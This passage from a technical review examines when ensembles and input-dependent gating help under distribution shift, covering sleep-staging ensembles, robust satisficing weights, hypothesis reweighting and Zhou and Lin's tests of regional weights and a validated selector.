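| CNN-GRU, one network | 90.5 | 77.1 |
| CNN-GRU, averaged parameters | 91.7 | 77.2 |
| CNN-GRU, ensemble of ten | 91.3 | 79.7 |

The ensembles gained about three times as much on the shifted groups as on familiar mice. That alone doesn't contradict Abe and colleagues, because the line relating accuracy under shift to accuracy on familiar mice can be steep. The results for networks with averaged parameters are harder to reconcile with a single line. The CNN-GRU version did slightly better than the CNN-GRU ensemble on familiar mice but 2.5 points worse under shift. This evidence is only suggestive, because the uncertainty intervals overlap a little and four of the five shifted groups have only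 four to eight recordings each. Spindle, an older single model of a different design, scored 79.6 under shift, level with the CNN-GRU ensemble.

Studies also disagree about how much ensembling itself helps. Yunis cites work by Zhang and Bottou (2023) in which an ensemble of small networks clearly beat one larger network on shifted data, although the two did about equally well on familiar data. Yang and colleagues (2025) found the same with an equal number of training steps, but Mandal and colleagues (2026) gained more from training the individual members better than from adding members.

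*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) derives when an ensemble beats a single model trained with the same total compute. It assumes that loss falls as a power of model size and of the amount of data, and that each member has the best balance of the two for its compute. Under these assumptions, each further increase in size reduces loss by less, and the reduction eventually becomes smaller than the gain from averaging. An ensemble with any fixed number of members therefore beats the single model once the models are large enough. The result concerns loss in general, not loss after a shift.

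Theory also suggests why averaging helps more as the shift gets worse. A decision tree divides the input space into cells and predicts the average training label in the cell that contains x. If only two of 1,000 training examples fall in that cell, the prediction is very noisy. Other random trees divide the space differently, so the cells containing x in several trees might together hold ten examples. For models of this kind, Clemens-Sewall and O'Reilly (2026), in *Ensembles of Random Partition-Based Models under Covariate Shift*, measure a shift by how little source probability these combined cells contain around typical target inputs. They prove that a large enough ensemble can learn at the best possible rate under some severe covariate shifts, and their analysis suggests that worse shifts need more trees. The trees all have equal weight, so averaging makes predictions far from the data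 more reliable without a gate.

None of this helps if the members make the same mistakes. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026) compares six models on 1,600 scans. Stacking was right on 95.75% of them, the best single model on 95.56%, and a simple average on 95.44%. The gap between stacking and the best model is three scans, which is well within chance. All six models were wrong on 52 scans, so a perfect gate that picked one model for each scan could have corrected only 19 of the best model's 71 errors, or 1.2% of all scans.

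Similarity between members is a particular problem with fine-tuning. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) explains that models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model tend to be too alike for averaging to help much, and that training and running several large models often takes too much compute anyway.

An ensemble can also lose to a different kind of model. In *Evaluating Uncertainty in Deep Gaussian Processes* (2025), a deep ensemble had a higher error than two models built from layers of Gaussian processes at every level of shift in a regression task, although its error hardly rose as the shift increased. In a classification task, the ensemble was the most accurate method at every level of shift.

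### Learned fixed weights against equal weights

Weights learned on familiar data can do worse than equal weights under shift, as they did in tests by Kumar and colleagues. Two recent methods address this problem, one by preparing for a bad shift and the other by using labels from the target data. Both use the same weights for every input, so neither is a gate.

Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin (2026), in *Robust Satisficing Ensemble*, prepare for changes in how often each label occurs. The user sets a loss τ that would be acceptable on the reference data. Let $q_0$ be the label frequencies there, q any other set of frequencies, and R(w, q) the loss of the ensemble with weights w under q. The fragility of the weights is

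$$\kappa_\tau(w) = \max_{q \ne q_0} \frac{R(w,q) - \tau}{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_0)},$$

the largest excess loss per unit of shift. The method looks for the weights with the lowest fragility. It alternates between finding the label frequencies that hurt the current weights most and adjusting the weights to them.

Suppose there are two equally common labels and τ is 0.45. One set of weights has a loss of 0.20 on the first label and 0.60 on the second, for an average of 0.40. Another has losses of 0.30 and 0.52, for an average of 0.41. The second set is slightly worse on the reference data, but the method selects it because its fragility is 0.14, compared with 0.38 for the first.

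Cetinkaya and colleagues combined eight language models with about 4 to 24 billion parameters each. In the hardest test, every example had the label that was most difficult for the models.

| Weights | Film reviews, five ratings | Questions, six types |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 25.1% | 61.7% |
| Fitted to average loss | 28.3% | 67.1% |
| Fitted to the worst group | 32.5% | 69.9% |
| Lowest fragility | 36.3% | 72.0% |

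The gains over equal weights are large, at 11 and 10 points. But a rule that always gave the difficult label would score 100% on these test sets, so the scores mostly measure how readily each combination gives that label. A few target labels would be enough to detect such an extreme shift.

The method's lead is smaller in more ordinary comparisons. Averaged over all levels of shift, it beat the best single model by 0.4 points on film reviews and by 2.8 on questions. On news headlines from later years than the training data, it scored 78.8%, against 78.2% for the best single model and 78.1% for weights fitted to average loss. On online comments, it beat the weights fitted to average loss by 2.0 points overall and by 2.9 for the worst-served demographic group. Raising τ improved accuracy under severe shift but lowered it when there was no shift. None of the baselines used weights that change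 with the input.

The second method, hypothesis reweighting, uses a few labelled target examples. In *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024) train one network with up to 100 small output layers, called heads, which learn from the same data but start from different random values. Each head's weight is proportional to $e^{-L_k}$, where $L_k$ is its total loss on the target examples. If one head makes one error on five examples and another makes three, their weights are in the ratio $e^{-1}$ to $e^{-3}$, or 0.88 to 0.12. Counting errors worked better than log loss, because one mislabelled example can raise a head's log loss enough to remove nearly all its weight.

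The method did best where people disagree about what a good answer is. On a standard benchmark for reward models, which predict the answers people prefer, weighting the heads equally scored 87.1%, below the original model's 88.4%. Reweighting with ten labelled examples from each kind of task scored 89.7%, but with only one example from each it scored 86.5%, worse than equal weighting. The best possible fixed weights, which Lee and colleagues chose using the test labels, would have scored 93.1%.

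Reweighting helped little under ordinary distribution shift. Lee and colleagues tested ensembles of small networks on the most extreme tenth of three regression datasets. Reweighting independently trained networks reduced the typical error by 5.5% on one dataset and by less than 1% on the other two. On four larger datasets with natural shifts, reweighting did not improve on equal weights. Lee and colleagues suspect that none of the heads had learned what the new data required. One of those four datasets consists of wildlife camera photographs, like those on which Jiang and colleagues gained 17 points over equal weights using a separate classifier for each camera. Lee and colleagues trained all their heads on the same photographs, so weighting could not favor heads trained on more relevant data.

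Lee and colleagues also tried weighting by entropy, which normally gives each input its own weights. On preference data, this scored 68.4%, compared with 83.4% for averaging the scores with equal weights and 85.7% for reweighting with five labelled examples.

### Regional weights against the best fixed weights

The earlier tests of distance weighting seldom isolate the benefit of varying the weights with the input. Density weights did well on digits, but Hoffman and colleagues compared them only with equal fixed weights. The vancomycin gate beat the best single model only when at least two blood measurements were available, and the ImageNet gate did not clearly outperform a well-chosen average of parameters.

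Zhou and Lin make the missing comparison directly, but use regions of the input space instead of distances. Their five base models are gradient boosting, a random forest, ridge regression, a small neural network and a nearest-neighbour model. They train each model on one source and then freeze it. The 12 shifts include those between houses in southern and northern California, bike rentals in successive years, white and red wine, and incomes in California and two poorer states.

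For each shift, Zhou and Lin draw a labelled probe of 512 examples from the target. They cluster the examples into eight regions by their inputs alone. Using 205 of the examples, they fit the best fixed weights and a separate set of weights for each region. All the weights are non-negative and sum to one, and a region with fewer than five examples keeps the fixed weights.

To estimate whether the regional weights will help, they split the 205 examples into five folds. They fit both kinds of weights on four folds, measure the difference in squared error on the fifth, and repeat this for every fold and for three random splits. The estimated gain is the average of the 15 differences. It can be negative because each region has only about 20 examples to estimate its weights from. They then refit both kinds of weights on all 205 examples and measure the actual gain on the rest of the target data.

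The table shows how well this estimate and some simpler measures predict the actual gain across the 12 shifts. Errors are in units of the variance of the source labels.

| Measure, from the same 205 examples | Rank correlation with actual gain | Mean error in predicting the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-fitted gain | 0.98 | 0.016 |
| Severity of the shift | 0.66 | 0.043 |
| Variation in loss between regions | 0.55 | 0.037 |
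| Advantage of the best model in each region | 0.47 | 0.044 |
| Gain measured on the fitting data | 0.36 | 0.026 |
| Disagreement between models | 0.02 | 0.052 |

Cross-fitting matters because separate regional weights include fixed weights as a special case, so they always look at least as good as fixed weights on the data used to fit them, even when they do worse on new data. For instance, regional weights did worse than fixed ones at predicting flight delays and household appliance energy use.

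The estimate was also right where the researchers' own predictions, written down before the later tests, were wrong. They expected no gain for gas turbine emissions, where the gain was largest, and a small gain for incomes, where there was none. In all ten cases with a gain or loss of at least 0.002, the estimate had the right sign.

The correlation of 0.98 is partly expected, because the estimate measures the same quantity as the final test on a smaller sample from the same target. It is more useful to know that about 200 labels were enough and that no simpler measure came close. With four more shifts, the correlation fell to 0.83. For a dataset of protein structures, the estimate had the wrong sign. For the popularity of news articles, the estimate was slightly negative, but the regional weights raised the loss by 7.13 times the variance of the source labels. Since a regionally weighted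 prediction can't fall outside the range of the base predictions, at least one base model must have been extremely wrong on some articles.

### What has to vary between regions

Zhou and Lin also ran a controlled experiment to test what produces a gain. They took the five models' predictions for bike rentals in the new year and added an error of fixed size in each of eight regions. They varied whether the pattern of errors was the same in every region and whether one model had no added error.

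| Pattern of added errors | One model escapes in each region | Gain over fixed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Same in every region | No | 0.000 |
| Same in every region | Yes, always the same one | 0.001 |
| Changes between regions | No | 0.000 |
| Changes between regions | Yes, a different one by region | 0.091 |

The zeros follow from how weighted averages work. If every model has the same added error, the combination has it too, whatever the weights. If the same model is free of the error everywhere, fixed weights can favour that model. Regional weights have an advantage only if the models fail in different places and each region still has a good model. Larger errors increased the gain when both conditions held but could not produce a gain on their own, so the severity of a shift is only a rough guide to the gain.

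The number of labels mattered as much. With perfect knowledge of the regions and the best weights, the gain would have been 0.12. The actual gain was 0.005 with 64 labels and still modest with 128, but it became substantial at 256 and reached 0.098 with 1,024. Even with 64 labels, the best possible weights for the learned regions would have gained 0.099, so finding the regions was not the main difficulty. But only about 27 of those 64 labels were available for fitting weights, fewer than four per region, so most regions kept the fixed weights.

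With five models, using separate weights in each of eight regions requires learning 32 numbers. An exponential distance gate requires only nine, but Zhou and Lin did not test one.

### Validating a gate before using it

In practice, one has to decide before seeing the test results whether to use a gate. Zhou and Lin therefore built a selector that starts from the best fixed weights and considers six alternatives. Five have weights that change with the input: regional weights, smooth weights like Wakayama and Sugasawa's, a neural gate, a linear gate and inverse-variance weights. The sixth is a fixed sum with an intercept and unrestricted coefficients.

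The selector fits all of these on 215 of the 512 labelled examples and compares them on another 92. It picks the alternative with the largest average improvement over the fixed weights, but uses it only if that improvement is more than 2.42 standard errors above zero. The threshold is stricter than usual because the best of six alternatives will often look good by luck. If the improvements on single examples have a standard deviation of 0.2, for instance, their average has a standard error of 0.021, so the average improvement has to exceed 0.05.

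Zhou and Lin fixed the procedure before downloading four new datasets, and ran it three times on each. Using every alternative without this check would have raised the loss in 40 of 72 cases. The worst case was on news articles, where the smooth weights had 30 times the loss of the fixed weights. The smooth weights need not be positive or sum to one. In development runs, their sums ranged from 0.48 to 1.68 and single weights fell as low as −3.3, so one bad base prediction can have a very large effect.

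The selector kept the fixed weights in 10 of the 12 runs. In the other two, both on bike rentals in Seoul, it chose the smooth weights and reduced the loss by 11% and 16%. It never did worse than the fixed weights, though twelve runs on four datasets don't guarantee that it never will. The check clearly prevented some large failures. The cross-fitted estimate for regional weights had been near zero on the Seoul data, so a poor result for one kind of gate doesn't mean that another kind won't work.

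It is easy to credit a gate with gains that don't depend on the input. On the original 12 shifts, the selector replaced the fixed weights in 22 of 36 runs, but in 11 of those it chose the unrestricted fixed sum. Such a sum can correct an error that all the models share. If all house prices fall by 30%, coefficients that sum to 0.7 can correct the predictions, whereas weights that sum to one can't when the models agree. Smooth weights without that restriction can make the same correction, so a fair test compares them with unrestricted fixed weights. In that comparison, their extra gain was practically unrelated to the estimated gain from regional weights (rank correlation 0.01).

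### Gates without target labels

Zhou and Lin also found that gates fitted only on source data can do worse than equal weights. They used held-out source examples to learn how the size of each base model's errors depends on the input, then applied the inverse-variance rule. On California houses, this raised the mean squared error by about 50% compared with equal weights. The rule is right for independent errors if the variances are correct, so the variances learned on southern houses probably did not rank the models correctly on northern ones.

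The form of the variance model may be part of the reason. Zhou and Lin used boosted decision trees, which treat every latitude beyond their training range like the edge of that range. The estimated errors therefore could not keep growing for houses further north. A gate with an explicit distance term could represent that growth.

Their study doesn't test weighting by distance from each model's own training data, because all five base models were trained on the same source. The regions record where an input lies among the target examples, not how far it is from a training set. The tests also cover only tabular data with numerical labels, small pools of models and a budget of 512 target labels. They show that changing the weights can help when models trained on the same data fail on different inputs, but they leave open how much weighting by distance would help when models have different source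 domains.
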